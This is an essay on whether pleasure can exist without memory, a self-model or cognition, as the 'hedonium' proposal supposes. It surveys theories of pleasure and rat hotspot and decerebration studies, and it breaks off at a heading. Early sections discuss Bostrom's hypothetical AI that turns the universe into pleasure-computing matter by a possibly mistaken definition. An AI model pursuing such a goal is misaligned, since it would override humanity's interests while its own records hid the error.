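# Whether pleasure can exist in minds without memory, self-models or cognition

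## The proposal to keep only the pleasure

Hedonium is a hypothetical kind of matter or computation arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible for the resources it uses. Nobody has made any. The idea comes from a small literature, part philosophy and part futurism, about what very advanced technology could do with the physical basis of experience. It assumes that the processes that generate pleasure would still generate it after an engineer had removed most of the mind around them. People can examine that assumption without such technology.

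The word "hedonium" goes back to March 2012, when Carl Shulman used it in a blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Shulman imagined computers that could emulate animal nervous systems using much less energy, and considered what their builders could do by optimising them for a single product. Hedonium is hardware that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium is hardware that yields the most pain. Shulman asked whether the two would be equally efficient. In a critical reply, Simon Knutsson (2017) defines H as the number of units of pleasure ("hedons") per joule or per computation, and D as the same figure for pain. Shulman's default expectation, by symmetry, was that H = D. Because H and D are rates rather than intensities, hedonium need not be ecstatic. If a million faint pleasures took less energy than one overwhelming pleasure equal to their total,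 an efficient builder would make the faint ones.

Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has said what a hedon, the supposed unit of pleasure, is. Whether a joule produces more fear or more pride has no clear meaning without units of fear and pride, and Knutsson thinks the same may be true of pleasure and pain. One candidate unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasantness that a person can detect, but a machine built to accumulate them might seem like a cheat to an observer. The objection is a good one against sums and ratios of pleasure. It is weaker against asking whether a system has any pleasure at all, just as one can ask whether a lamp is on without a unit of brightness.

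The best-known version of the proposal is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is pleasure. It turns matter into computronium, the best possible material for computing, and runs digital minds in states of euphoria. To save computing resources, it leaves out "any mental faculties that are not essential for the experience of pleasure", and might simulate only the reward circuitry, without memory, sensory perception, executive function or language. It might simulate that circuitry roughly, skipping the lower-level activity of neurons. It might also replace common computations with a lookup table, which is a stored list of answers, or let many minds share most of their underlying machinery. In another passage, quoted in Haggstrom's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), Bostrom adds that simulating an existing human brain is not the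 most efficient way to produce pleasure.

Keeping only the pleasure is attractive because it could produce far more pleasure from the same energy. Suppose a mind spends a fraction *f* of its energy on the process that generates its pleasure, and the rest on seeing, planning, remembering and talking. If that process works just as well alone, an engineer who deletes everything else gets 1/*f* times as much pleasure from the same energy. If *f* were one fiftieth, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be fifty times as much. But if the process only amounts to pleasure when it runs alongside the rest, the engineer gets none. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defines hedonium by pleasure per kilogram and second instead of per joule, but the incentive to delete everything else is the same.

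Bostrom's list of dispensable faculties does not mention a self-model (a system's representation of itself as one thing distinct from the world) or appraisal (the evaluation, conscious or not, of what an event means for one's goals). The same reasoning applies to both, since each uses resources and neither is obviously part of feeling good. Removing such faculties leaves a stripped-down mind, which keeps the processes that generate pleasure and lacks some or all of the rest. Some people find this prospect attractive enough to act on, and jacktlab, in *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, proposes a research project to make hedonium.

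In Bostrom's account, the AI takes only those shortcuts that do not spoil the pleasure *according to its definition of pleasure*. If that definition is wrong, the AI could fill galaxies with machinery that meets it but feels nothing, and the AI's own records would not show the error.

### Feeling, pleasantness and value

Discussions of hedonium often conflate whether the reduced system would feel anything, whether that feeling would be pleasant, and whether the pleasure would be valuable.

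Whether a stripped-down mind would feel anything is a question about phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to taste a lemon but, as far as anyone can tell, not to have one's kidneys filter blood. Whether the feeling would be pleasant is a question about valence, the positive or negative side of an experience. Many experiences have almost no valence. A person looking at a grey wall, for example, may feel neither good nor bad about it. So a stripped-down mind could be conscious and still contain no pleasure. Pleasure, in the sense that matters for hedonium, is an experience that feels good. Psychologists use the word "liking" for the measurable reaction to a reward, which may or may not come with any feeling.

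People can agree on everything else about hedonium and still disagree about its value. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists several positions on what gives a being moral standing. Some philosophers require sentience, which the agenda defines as the capacity for valenced experience. Others think consciousness is enough without valence, and others look to desires or agency that need not be conscious. Bostrom and Haggstrom also disagree about value. Bostrom would let an AI convert almost the whole accessible universe to hedonium but keep the Milky Way for people and animals. Haggstrom doubts that anyone who placed great weight on morality could make that exception. Their argument supposes that hedonium is conscious and feels pleasure. The cases in the following sections concern that supposition rather than hedonium's value.

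Valence has had less attention than consciousness. The Global Priorities Institute notes that there are relatively few well-developed theories of valenced experience, and that it is unclear whether the existing philosophical ones can yield empirical criteria as specific as those of some theories of consciousness. Even if researchers could prove that a stripped-down mind was conscious, they would still have no accepted test for whether it felt pleasure.

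### Two families of theory

In *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, Daniel Pallies divides accounts of what makes an experience pleasant into two broad families and gives each a minimal definition.

On the felt-quality theory, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. More exactly, there is a set of felt qualities such that, necessarily, an experience is a pleasure if and only if it has one of them. Ben Bramble holds that every pleasure contains the same distinctive feeling of pleasantness. Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness, which is a dimension along which all sounds vary rather than a sound of its own. The standing objection, which goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is that a back massage and a good proof do not seem to have any feeling in common. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Bramble replies that the feeling can be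 very faint and scattered in small bits throughout the experience, so people miss it.

On the attitudinal theory, an experience is a pleasure because its subject takes a favourable attitude to it, such as liking or wanting it. In Chris Heathwood's version, which is the most exact, a sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if its subject, at that time, wants that very sensation to be occurring and wants it for its own sake. The pleasures of the massage and the proof then need to share only an attitude, not a feeling. The difficulty is that it seems natural to say that people want pleasures because they are pleasant, whereas the theory says that they are pleasant because people want them.

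What a builder can delete while keeping pleasure depends partly on how pleasure is defined. If pleasure is a felt quality, the definition does not require memory, a self-model or thought, but it also does not specify which physical processes produce the quality. If pleasure is an attitude, the system must have both an experience and a desire directed at it, so the builder must keep whatever makes such desires possible. Attitudinal theorists disagree about what a desire is, and therefore about how much that includes. Pallies, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, argues that if the relevant attitudes do not necessarily come with any particular feeling, pleasure can be radically disconnected from how an experience feels. A builder who relied on that kind of theory might produce a great deal of desire without any good feeling.

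A separate disagreement, which cuts across both families, is about how much else must be going on for pleasure to exist, and it bears on hedonium more directly than either definition does. A 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* describes an old and simple picture of pleasure as a momentary experience that "requires nothing much more extended in order to exist". The proposal to make hedonium assumes this picture. Elizabeth Anscombe rejected it. She argued that to say someone did a thing for pleasure is to give a reason, and that a reason makes sense only against a background of evaluation and motivation that no momentary feeling could supply. Bennett Helm built a positive theory in the same spirit, on which pleasures and pains are "felt evaluations" that get their character from the larger patterns of concern to which they belong. If Helm is right, a feeling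 separated from its pattern of concern would not be a pleasure at all.

The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) gives two counterexamples to Helm's view that pleasure and pain require large patterns of concern. On that view, a baby would need suitable background concerns before it could enjoy nursing, which is hard to believe. And a dying patient who no longer cares about keeping a working body, and wants only a quick death, should feel no pain from an injury, or even enjoy it as a sign that the end is near, and so would not need morphine. These examples seem to defeat Helm's requirement. But they support hedonium much less than they might appear to, because a baby still has perception, a body, some learning and nearly all of a brain. The entry suggests only that any functional role pleasure has may be "relatively small and local", of a kind that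 humans share with simpler animals.

### Functionalism and grain

A computer can contain pleasure only if pleasure does not require living tissue. The usual reason for thinking it doesn't is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, so any system with the right organisation has that state, whatever the system is made of.

"The right organisation" can mean very different things, depending on how detailed the description is. For example, two children might both work out that seven times eight is 56, one by recalling the multiplication table and the other by adding up eight sevens on paper. They do the same thing under a coarse-grained description, which mentions only broad roles, but not under a fine-grained one, which includes the steps. A coarse description of a brain might mention a part that registers reward and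 a part that chooses actions, while a fine one would go down to neurons and circuits.

Bostrom's lookup table preserves inputs and outputs but discards the steps between them, like a child who knows an answer by heart. It therefore preserves pleasure only if those steps do not matter. The Global Priorities Institute treats this as an open question, because even if two systems with exactly the same functional organisation would have the same experiences, consciousness might still require a narrow range of functional states, close to those of biological brains. A later case, in which someone scatters the cells of a brain, is a much harder test of how much functional detail must be preserved.

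Functionalism only partly supports the hedonium proposal. It allows pleasure to exist on new hardware, but it also defines pleasure partly by its relations to other states, and those are the states that the engineer wants to remove. The *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) describes one theory that makes this problem especially serious. According to Patrick Butlin, who draws on work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, pleasure and displeasure are the interface between motivation and cognition. An animal that acts towards goals needs to represent how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and it combines the two to work out the value of each action. On this theory, pleasure brings the body's needs into the calculation. For example, soup tastes better to a hungry person, and the better taste raises the value that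 the planning system gives to walking to the kitchen for soup.

If the planning is removed, then on a strict reading of Butlin's theory the remaining state is no longer pleasure, because it no longer plays the role that made it pleasure. A defender of hedonium can reply that the state would still guide choices if there were any to guide, and that this is enough to make it pleasure, just as a light switch is still a switch in a house without bulbs. Functionalists don't agree on whether a state must actually play its role or only be fit to play it, and much of the disagreement over stripped-down minds is about this question.

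Two other doubts concern the material that runs the computation and the computation's connection to the world. Paul Thagard, in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, argues that the material matters because real information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on the material that carries out the processing. This is a problem for a proposal whose whole aim is to save energy. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, doubts that copying descriptions of happy states would add genuine happiness, because symbols inside a process mean something only if they correspond to objects in reality. If Armstrong is right, a system cut off from the world might feel no joy even if it contained a perfect description of it.

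### What a missing part can show

Since nobody can inspect a piece of hedonium, the evidence has to come from minds in which some capacity is absent or reduced. Some of these minds are real, such as those of animals after surgery and patients with brain damage, and others are imagined in thought experiments. In either case, one clear example of a creature that has pleasures but lacks memory, for example, is enough to show that pleasure does not require memory.

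The reverse inference is much weaker. If pleasure disappears when a part is removed, the part may have been a component of pleasure, or it may only have supplied something pleasure needs, as a power cable does for a radio. The stronger evidence therefore comes from cases where pleasure survives the loss of a part, but this evidence has two limits.

The rest of the brain may compensate for what is lost. A person can live without the left kidney, or without the right one, but this doesn't show that people can live without kidneys. In the same way, pleasure might survive the loss of memory in one patient and the loss of a self-model in another, but not the loss of both, if each can support it when the other is gone. Cases that remove one thing at a time cannot rule this out, and hedonium removes nearly everything at once. When damage comes early in life, surviving tissue may also take over some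 functions of the missing tissue over time. The case then shows that pleasure can occur without that tissue, but not that it can occur without the functions the tissue normally performs.

The other limit is that evidence of feeling comes mostly from what people say and what animals do, and a system stripped down to reward circuitry can neither speak nor act. The absence of speech and behavior would therefore not be evidence that it felt nothing. Activity in its circuits would not settle whether it felt pleasure either, because scientists learned to associate such activity with pleasure by studying creatures that could speak or act.

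Even people with intact brains give unreliable reports of their feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research suggesting that tasks demanding attention reduce resting activity in the brain, perhaps including the activity that represents how one currently feels. If so, looking closely at a pleasure may make it harder to find. This possibility slightly helps the case for hedonium, since it allows for pleasures that nobody notices. It also weakens any argument that depends on people being sure of what they felt.

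Because of these limits, the evidence gets worse as the cases come closer to hedonium. Patients who can describe their pleasures clearly still have most of their brains, and an animal that has lost most of its brain cannot describe anything. Thought experiments avoid this problem because their inventors can stipulate exactly what is missing. But they produce only a judgement about what a theory of pleasure implies, and someone who finds the implication absurd can always give up the theory.

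## Brain sites that amplify liking in the rat

Much of what scientists know about how brains produce pleasure comes from rats. Kent Berridge and colleagues at the University of Michigan have found several small sites in the rat brain, which they call hedonic hotspots, where a drug or a pulse of light makes the animal react to sugar as though it tasted better. Someone who wanted to build hedonium by keeping the pleasure and discarding the rest of the brain would probably start with these sites.

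### The taste reactivity test

A rat cannot rate its pleasure, so experimenters watch its mouth and paws. Jacob Steiner described the method for human infants in 1973, and Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted it for rats a few years later, as Castro (2016) recounts in *Cortical and Subcortical Mechanisms of Pleasure and Motivation*. On its first day of life, a baby licks its lips rhythmically at the taste of sugar water and gapes at bitter quinine. Apes, monkeys, rats and mice make similar movements.

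Before the test, a surgeon implants a thin tube that opens inside the rat's mouth, so the rat can taste a solution without having to approach, choose or pick up anything. The rat stands on a transparent floor above an angled mirror, which reflects its face into a video camera, while a pump delivers one millilitre of the solution over one minute. An observer who does not know which drug the rat received then reviews the video frame by frame.

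*Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens* lists the movements that scorers count. Rhythmic tongue protrusions along the midline, tongue protrusions to the side, and licking of the paws are signs of liking. Gapes, head shakes, face washing, flailing forelimbs and chin rubbing are signs of disgust. Letting the solution drip out, ordinary grooming and rhythmic mouth movements are neutral. Some movements are much more frequent than others, so scorers group them into standard bins that give common and rare movements equal weight. The liking score is the total for the movements that are signs of liking.

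### Separating liking from wanting

A rat that eats more sugar may like it more, or may only want it more. Researchers long confused the two because liking and wanting usually rise and fall together. The best-known case of this confusion involved the chemical messenger dopamine. In 1980 Roy Wise proposed that dopamine connections turn sensory signals into pleasure, which seemed to imply that an animal without dopamine would enjoy nothing.

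Berridge and Terry Robinson tested this by poisoning the dopamine neurons of rats until only about 1% of their normal dopamine remained. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) report in *Pleasure systems in the brain* that the rats' liking reactions to sweetness were completely intact. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, also rate a sweet taste as highly as other people do. Drugs that disrupt dopamine can make people want cocaine less without lowering their ratings of how pleasant it is. The human results matter because they concern reported pleasure and not just tongue movements.

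In experiments that raised dopamine, animals pursued rewards more vigorously but showed no increase in liking reactions. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward, and rats with extra dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a structure low in the front of the brain, worked harder for sugar when they met a cue for it. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found an even greater difference between eating and liking when they stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger, with electrodes. The rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but sweet tastes produced no more liking reactions than before and sometimes produced gapes. By the mid-1990s Wise had given up the idea that dopamine measures pleasure.

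Bostrom's AI might save resources by simulating only the reward circuitry, but "reward" covers both liking and wanting. A copy of the dopamine system alone might contain a great deal of wanting but no pleasure.

### Hotspots and coldspots

To find the sites that control liking, experimenters inject a droplet of a drug into one part of the brain and then give the taste test. To see how far the drug acted, they stain slices of the brain for Fos, a protein that many drugs cause the affected neurons to make. The stained cells form a plume around the injection, and its size shows roughly which tissue was responsible for the change in behavior.

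The table shows where this method has located hotspots. One further site, in the olfactory tubercle, has its own account below.

| Structure | Position of the hotspot | Chemicals that increase liking there |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | Front upper part of the medial shell | Opioids, endocannabinoids, orexin, muscimol |
| Ventral pallidum | Rear end | Opioids, orexin |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Towards the front | Opioids, orexin |
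| Insula | Far rear | Opioids, orexin |
| Parabrachial nucleus (brainstem) | In or near the nucleus | Benzodiazepines |

Endocannabinoids are the brain's own counterparts to the active compounds in cannabis. Orexin is a chemical signal that only the hypothalamus produces. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, orexin is involved in both hunger and arousal, which suggests one way hunger could make food taste better.

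The hotspots are small even relative to the structures that contain them. A rat's nucleus accumbens occupies nearly ten cubic millimetres, and its opioid hotspot only about one. Smith, Mahler and colleagues report in *Hedonic Hotspots* that DAMGO, a drug that stimulates mu opioid receptors, can raise liking reactions to as much as four times their usual number when it acts in this hotspot. If hotspots grow in proportion to the brain, a human one would be about a cubic centimetre.

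Opioids increase eating almost everywhere in the accumbens, but they increase liking only in the hotspot. In a coldspot towards the rear of the medial shell, the same drugs cut liking reactions to about half, while DAMGO still makes rats eat more. This is some of the best evidence that liking and wanting are separate processes, since one injection reduces liking and increases wanting. Castro also found a long coldspot in the cortex, between the hotspots in the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula. Morales and Berridge (2026) confirmed all three areas by stimulating neurons with light instead of drugs.

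Whether stimulating a hotspot increases liking depends on the chemical used as well as the place. In the accumbens hotspot, extra dopamine makes rats want food more but leaves liking unchanged. In the ventral pallidum hotspot, a drug that blocks the inhibitory messenger GABA increases eating as much as an opioid does, but it doesn't increase liking. So neither hotspot produces pleasure whenever it is active. A simulation that represented a hotspot as a single level of activity would not distinguish activity that increases liking from activity that increases only wanting.

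### Damage to the ventral pallidum

A site that can increase liking may not be necessary for ordinary liking. Damage to the nucleus accumbens or the prefrontal cortex doesn't reduce a rat's normal reactions to sugar. But when Howard Cromwell and Berridge destroyed the area containing the hotspot in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the accumbens, sugar no longer produced any liking reactions. The rats gaped at it as if it were quinine. Berridge and Kringelbach consider this site more crucial to normal liking than any other known site, at least for tastes.

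Smith and colleagues describe an apparently similar human case, a drug user whose overdose damaged part of the ventral pallidum on both sides of the brain. Afterwards he had a depressed mood, lost all craving for drugs and reported no pleasure from alcohol. But he gained twenty pounds in a year, so he did not refuse food as the rats did. Nobody knows how much of the hotspot he lost.

Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that damage to the ventral pallidum produces disgust because it frees other circuits, deeper in the forebrain, that the pallidum normally inhibits. If so, part of the pallidum's function is to suppress disgust, and damaging it could remove liking even if some of the mechanisms of pleasure were elsewhere. The loss of liking therefore doesn't show that pleasure arises only in the ventral pallidum.

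The site also responds to unpleasant tastes. In *Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice*, Tanaka and Tanabe (2026) identified active cells by checking whether the gene for Fos had switched on. About 1.2% of cells in the rear ventral pallidum were active after bitter quinine, against 0.3% after water, while a sweet solution made no significant difference. In earlier recordings from rats, neurons there fired faster for tastes the animal liked. Tanaka and Tanabe suggest that a sweet taste may cause a burst too short for their method to detect. Even so, the hotspot seems to contain a mixture of neurons, only some of which may be involved in pleasure.

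### How hotspots work together

An opioid injection in either the accumbens hotspot or the ventral pallidum hotspot activates the other, and liking increases only if both take part. Kyle Smith and Berridge injected the opioid DAMGO into the accumbens hotspot and, at the same time, naloxone, which blocks opioids, into the pallidum hotspot. Liking did not rise. The Fos plume in the accumbens also shrank, so blocking opioids in the pallidum had reduced activity in the accumbens. The rats still ate as much extra food as they did after DAMGO alone.

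Different chemicals can depend on one another in the same way. In *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler (2018) found that an endocannabinoid could not increase liking in the accumbens hotspot when naloxone blocked opioids there, even though naloxone alone left normal liking unchanged. Building hedonium may therefore be harder than it looks. A single hotspot might take few resources to run, but intense liking seems to need several at once, in different parts of the brain.

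In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) looked for another site in this network. The olfactory tubercle lies beneath the accumbens and has similar cells and connections, but it receives a lot of information about smells. Earlier work had linked its front inner (anteromedial) part to approaching food odours and its front outer (anterolateral) part to avoiding odours that signal danger.

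Thirteen rats had injections in the inner part and twelve in the outer part. Each rat received, on different days and in a balanced order, DAMGO, orexin, muscimol (which imitates GABA) or a drug-free control solution. Twenty-five minutes after each injection, it tasted a 1% sugar solution, which was weak enough to leave room for liking to increase. In the inner part, liking rose to 173% of the control level after DAMGO, 183% after orexin and 198% after muscimol. DAMGO and orexin also reduced the rare disgust reactions to 36% and 49% of the control level. In the outer part, no drug increased liking, and DAMGO lowered it to 61%. Since three quite different drugs increased liking in the same place, a side effect of one drug is unlikely to explain the increase. However, Murata and Berridge tested only one dose of each drug, so the largest possible effect is unknown.

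They also compared Fos in six other rats given DAMGO and six given the control solution. DAMGO in the tubercle seemed to activate the hotspots in the ventral pallidum and the orbitofrontal cortex, but neither increase remained significant after correcting for the 22 regions examined. The only reported increase that remained significant was in the ventral tegmental area, whose dopamine neurons project to the accumbens. These results only weakly suggest that the tubercle recruits other hotspots, and the naloxone experiments are much better evidence for a network.

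The result that matters most for hedonium is that the drugs increased liking only when the rats had something to taste. Murata and Berridge saw no liking reactions in the minutes after the injections, before the pump started delivering sugar.

A study from a different laboratory suggests another reason why a hotspot might do nothing in isolation. In *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of a large class of accumbens neurons, those with D1 dopamine receptors, while mice that were not hungry drank condensed milk. In the front part of the medial shell, this activity fell when a mouse started drinking and recovered afterwards. In the rear part, it briefly rose. When the researchers used light to keep the front neurons active, all thirteen mice licked less. Stimulating the rear neurons had no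 significant effect on average.

The mice may have wanted the milk less without liking it less, since licking at a spout is not a taste reactivity score. But the division between front and rear matches the one in rats, and the direction of the effect fits the muscimol results, because muscimol quiets neurons. Accumbens neurons mostly inhibit the cells they connect to, and one hypothesis is that a pause in their firing releases those cells from inhibition. If so, the accumbens contributes to liking partly through pauses that have an effect only when there are other cells to release, and running the accumbens neurons alone could not reproduce that contribution.

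### Whether pleasure needs a sensation

The Michigan researchers describe pleasure as a gloss that the brain paints on sensations. According to Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting*, sweetness enters the brain as a mere sensation, and the hotspots help to make it pleasant. If this is right, a hotspot without a sensation to act on might be fully active and have nothing to make pleasant.

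The experiments don't prove that the drugged rats felt no pleasure before they tasted the sugar. Tongue protrusions and paw licks are reactions to something in the mouth. A rat that felt contentment about nothing in particular would have no reason to make them, so the test would miss it. The absence of these reactions before the sugar shows only that the drugs don't directly trigger the movements. Smith and colleagues say it is an open question whether pleasure could arise without any sensory stimulus.

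There is some evidence that stimulating a hotspot can be rewarding even without sugar. Berridge and Kringelbach report that rats come to prefer a place where they have received opioid injections in the accumbens hotspot. Wanting alone does not easily explain this, because DAMGO injections farther back in the medial shell increase wanting for food just as strongly but do not create the preference. The simplest explanation is that the injections in the hotspot felt good, or at least caused a positive state that the rats associated with the place. But the rats could still see, smell and touch the place and feel their own bodies, and the injections may have made some of those sensations more pleasant.

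The philosopher Murat Aydede argues in *A Contemporary Account of Sensory Pleasure* (2017) that pleasantness always needs a sensation. He uses "sensation" for experiences that carry information about physical features, such as colours, flavours and heat, in the world or in one's body. The pleasantness of a taste carries no information about any further feature of the food. The same peach skin, for example, may feel pleasant to one person, horrible to another and neutral to most. Aydede concludes that pleasantness is a way in which a sensation is modified, so it cannot exist without one, just as a limp cannot exist without walking.

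This conclusion does not follow just from the fact that pleasantness is not a sensation. A cheerful mood doesn't carry information about colour or heat either, and it is not obvious which sensation it modifies. People sometimes wake up happy for no reason they can identify. G. E. Moore held early on that pleasure is a distinctive feeling, a view Aydede rejects. If Moore was right, the feeling normally accompanies tastes and sounds, but nothing in its definition prevents it from occurring by itself.

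Objectless moods do not refute Aydede's account, which covers only the pleasantness of sensations. It could be extended to a mood that makes many sensations slightly more pleasant at once, including those of breathing and body warmth. A conscious person nearly always has some sensations, so ordinary life provides no clear case of pleasure without them. Only a mind with no sensations could settle the matter, and nobody knows how to detect pleasure in such a mind.

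Aydede and Heathwood both require a sensation for pleasure, but Heathwood also requires the subject to want it. Aydede objects that a creature would then need to be able to think about its own sensations before it could enjoy anything, which he finds incredible. That requirement would probably exclude rats and newborn babies. Aydede's own requirement is much easier for a simple mind to meet, since the creature only has to have the sensation.

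A builder of hedonium could meet the requirement for a sensation. Bostrom's list of dispensable faculties includes sensory perception, and if Aydede is right, removing every sensation along with it would remove the pleasure. But sensations don't require perceiving the world, as dreams show. A builder could keep a process that generated one unchanging sweet taste, along with whatever makes sweetness pleasant, and leave out eyes, ears, memory and language. Each unit of pleasure would then take more energy, though perhaps only slightly more. The need for a sensation therefore rules out the most extreme version of the proposal, a pleasure process with nothing else, but not all stripped-down minds.

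### Whether liking reactions reveal a feeling

All of this evidence depends on movements, and a sceptic can say that they are reflexes that involve no pleasure, like the kick that follows a tap below the knee. The basic circuits for the rat's reactions are in the brainstem, and rats with no forebrain still react this way. Not all scientists describe the movements in terms of pleasure. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* counts tongue protrusions and paw licks as "ingestive" responses, a term for taking in food that doesn't imply enjoyment.

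Berridge and Kringelbach reply that the forebrain controls the reactions in an intact animal, so they are "not mere brainstem reflexes". The reactions also depend on more than taste. Castro points out that sugar and weak salt water taste quite different but produce the same liking reactions. A rat normally gapes at very concentrated salt water, but if experimenters deplete its body of salt, it responds to the same liquid with the tongue movements it would make to sugar, and neurons in the ventral pallidum hotspot change their firing to match. Hunger strengthens liking reactions to sugar, and a full stomach weakens them.

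The hotspot experiments give further reasons to doubt that the drugs merely stimulate muscles. Smith and colleagues note that the injections increase several coordinated movements, and only when a pleasant taste is present. The injections do not increase movement in general, since disgust reactions often become rarer.

These replies show that the reactions reflect how good the taste is for the animal in its current state, so liking is not a fixed response to a chemical on the tongue. The evidence shows that the rat's brain evaluates the taste, but it leaves open whether the rat enjoys it, because a system can evaluate something without feeling anything. A program could rate salt water as good when the salt in a simulated body was low and as bad when it was high, and few people would think that this alone made the program conscious.

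Berridge and Kringelbach accept this distinction and hold that the reaction can occur without the feeling even in ordinary people, citing experiments with images shown too briefly to see. They think the reactions probably evolved first, and that conscious pleasure came later, in some species, when more elaborate circuits linking the cortex with deeper structures began to translate core liking into a feeling. Smith and colleagues likewise presume that conscious pleasure always includes core liking but needs a further stage of processing, perhaps in the cortex.

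If Berridge and Kringelbach are right, an isolated hotspot has no sensation to make pleasant and lacks whatever further stage turns liking into a feeling. That stage would be much harder for a builder to add than a sensation, because nobody knows what it consists of or how large it is. One candidate is the middle front part of the orbitofrontal cortex. In human brain scans, its activity follows reported pleasure more closely than that of most other regions, and falls as people tire of a particular food. But Berridge and Kringelbach also note that lobotomy, which removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobe, left patients with most of their pleasures, as far as anyone could tell. The region may therefore register pleasure that other parts of the brain produce. If the further stage depends on the cortex, an animal without a cortex could still lick its lips at sugar but would not enjoy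 the taste.

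## Rats without a forebrain and children without a cortex

Experiments on hedonic hotspots leave most of the brain in place, so they cannot show how much of it pleasure needs. Rats whose whole forebrain has been surgically disconnected from the brainstem still react to sugar almost normally. A rare disorder destroys nearly all of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, before birth, yet many children who have it smile and laugh. If these rats and children enjoy anything, then whatever turns liking into a feeling needs little or no cortex.

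### Rats with only a brainstem

Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren developed the rat version of the taste reactivity test partly because of animals like these. Grill (2014) recalls in *Oral-Facial Reactivity to Gustatory Stimuli* that rats with very large brain injuries neither look for food nor approach it, so researchers can't tell from how much they eat how they respond to its taste.

In a decerebrate rat, a complete cut across the top of the midbrain stops all nerve signals from the forebrain to the brainstem. Of the known hotspots, only the one in or near the parabrachial nucleus lies below the cut. Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, compared ten decerebrate rats with twelve intact ones. The decerebrate rats did nothing spontaneously except groom, and they kept their fur in good order. A pinch on the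 tail or a splash of water could make them run, jump and climb with good coordination.

Rats without a forebrain (decerebrate rats) accepted and rejected tastes with the same mouth movements as intact rats. In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, Grill and Norgren (1978) then tested whether hunger or illness could change these reactions. When hungry, the decerebrate rats accepted a taste that they had rejected when full, as intact rats do. The experimenters also repeatedly paired a new taste with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. Intact rats came to reject the taste, but the decerebrate rats accepted it as readily as before.

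The result about hunger matters because liking reactions change with the state of the body, which is one reason to think they are more than reflexes. If a brainstem can make that change alone, it is poor evidence of anything in the forebrain, including a feeling. However, a later experiment casts doubt on the result. Kaplan et al. (2000), in *Food deprivation does not potentiate glucose taste reactivity responses*, gave decerebrate rats five concentrations of glucose, from zero to 25%, and recorded the activity of their mouth muscles. The rats responded more to stronger solutions, much as intact rats do. But nearly a day without food, which increases the response in intact rats, made no difference at any concentration.

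The two results may be compatible. In *The Neuroanatomical Axis for Control of Energy Balance*, Grill and Kaplan (2002) conclude that the isolated brainstem responds normally to signals of fullness from the gut but does not make a rat eat more after a fast. In the 1978 experiment, full stomachs may have made the rats reject the taste, rather than hunger making it taste better. If so, a rat still needs its forebrain for hunger to make sugar taste better.

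Grill and Norgren also studied ten thalamic rats, which had lost everything above and in front of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex. These rats had more of their brain left than the decerebrate ones and did better in most ways. They climbed their cages, resisted gravity and examined objects with their snouts almost like intact rats, although they groomed themselves badly. Yet they rejected every taste, including sugar, with the movements that rats normally make in response to quinine.

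Grill proposes that higher brain structures influence whether the brainstem accepts or rejects a taste, but which neurons do this is unknown. The ventral pallidum is an obvious candidate, since damage there makes an otherwise intact rat gape at sugar. Researchers first attributed this rejection to damage in the lateral hypothalamus. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, careful mapping later showed that damage to the nearby ventral pallidum was mainly responsible. Perhaps thalamic rats lose the pallidum but keep some disgust circuits that it normally inhibits. A decerebrate rat loses the influence of both, which would explain why its brainstem can accept sugar.

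The rejection may also depend on hunger. In 1981 Steven Fluharty and Grill found that rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus rejected sugar after a tube feeding. The rats reacted normally to sugar when they had gone without food, so they could still make liking reactions.

Thalamic rats, which had lost the structures above the thalamus, showed no liking reactions, but disconnecting the thalamus and its neighbours as well restored these reactions. Someone trying to make hedonium by deleting parts of a mind could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion from testing each deletion separately, and a system stripped to the wrong level might produce disgust instead of liking.

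Nobody knows whether a decerebrate rat enjoys sugar. If it does, pleasure needs no forebrain and at most one of the known hotspots. If it doesn't, scientists need some reason besides these movements to attribute pleasure to an intact rat.

### Newborns with anencephaly

In anencephaly, the top of the skull and most of the forebrain fail to develop, and babies usually die within hours or days of birth. In *The gustofacial response* (1973), Jacob Steiner described such infants reacting to sweet and bitter tastes much as other newborns do.

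The brainstem can therefore produce the expression of liking without a working forebrain in people as well as in rats. But these observations cover only brief reactions to something in the mouth, so they are open to the same doubt as the experiments on decerebrate rats. Having favourite activities or recognising family might be better signs of feeling. The babies die too young to develop these signs, but children with hydranencephaly often live long enough to do so.

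### What hydranencephaly leaves in place

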